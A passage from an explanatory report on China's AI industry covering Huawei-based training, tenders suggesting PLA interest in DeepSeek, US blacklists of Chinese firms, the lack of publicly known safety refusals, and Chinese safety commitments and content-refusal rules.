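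Huawei designs the chips, the software and the models, so it can adjust each to suit the others. Its customers have found it harder to train models on its chips. iFlytek, a speech-technology company that turned to Huawei because of American controls, said in 2025 that Ascend chips had at first been only about 20 per cent as efficient as Nvidia's for training its reasoning model. After months of joint work with Huawei, the figure was close to 80 per cent. Huawei engineers were on site during DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2, according to the *Financial Times*, though DeepSeek has published no account of it. In January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware.

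The burden is therefore mostly extra time and engineering work, at least for firms that Huawei helps. These are the companies' own figures, and both Huawei and its customers gain politically from reporting success. But DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because its training had used less computing power.

### Military use of DeepSeek and Qwen

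Reuters searched patents, research papers and tenders in 2025 and found a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that mentioned DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had promoted a military vehicle as running on DeepSeek, and that a university team said its DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry, and accused the company of willingly helping the armed forces.

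Such records are good evidence that military units want these models, but weaker evidence that the units use them, because a tender is a request and a developer's claim about a prototype may be advertising. Classified purchases may never become public.

The records contain even less about the developers' role. The PLA can download the weights, or buy a server from a contractor who has installed them, without telling DeepSeek. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 prohibited "military use in any way", and an early Zhipu licence had a similar ban. DeepSeek released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such limit. Nobody has reported that either company tried to enforce its ban against the PLA. The records would have to show that DeepSeek staff did military work, or that the PLA had a contract with DeepSeek itself, to support the official's accusation.

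### American lists of Chinese AI firms

The United States names Chinese AI firms on two main lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies on it generally cannot receive goods covered by American export rules without a licence, which officials usually refuse. iFlytek and the computer-vision company SenseTime have been on it since 2019 because of surveillance in Xinjiang. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 for supporting military modernisation, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In June 2026 the department postponed adding more than 100 Chinese companies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

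The Pentagon's section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" has narrower effects. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not contract with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties either. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025. Tencent called this a mistake, denied being a military supplier and said it expected no effect on its business. Alibaba and Baidu were added on 8 June 2026. Both had earlier denied having military ties that would justify a listing. After the *Financial Times* reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of helping the PLA against American targets, the company called the memo "completely false".

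A listing does not prove that a company arms the PLA, because the definition also covers companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", for example by taking part in certain state research programmes. Most large Chinese technology firms have had some state support. The denials are not conclusive either, because a company could truthfully deny being a military supplier even if the army uses its open-weight models.

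China retaliated on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barring government bodies from buying the products of 46 others, mostly defence firms, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese export-control research body.

### Refusing the state on safety grounds

No Chinese AI firm is publicly known to have refused a state demand on safety grounds. One reason may be that the state seldom needs a firm's agreement. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's because Claude is closed, whereas the PLA can take an open-weight model and retrain it. Chinese executives may also object to fewer government uses of AI than Amodei did.

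A company could also have refused without outsiders knowing, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. Companies have suffered for open defiance even in commercial matters. In 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's record share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion for data violations, a year after it listed in New York against regulators' wishes. Companies do bargain in private. Chambers notes that the rules on foreign investment let them consult officials, explain themselves and change a deal before any prohibition.

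The lack of known refusals is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers care less about safety, but it does suggest that nobody outside China can rely on them to warn the public about a dangerous government demand. American firms offer only a little more reassurance, since most of Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Safety commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. They were to publish their frameworks for doing this by February 2025, but none of the three Chinese companies met the deadline.

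In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised safety teams, red-team testing, data protection and more openness about their models' limits. These promises resemble Western ones, except that they set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

Binding rules go further on content. Public chatbots need official approval, and under a 2024 technical standard a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, many of them political. The Chinese state thus requires AI firms to train their models to refuse some questions, while its army can retrain the industry's models. A developer's safeguards also depend heavily on hosting. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model itself as only moderately safe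 and the hosted service, which has a separate filter, as much safer.
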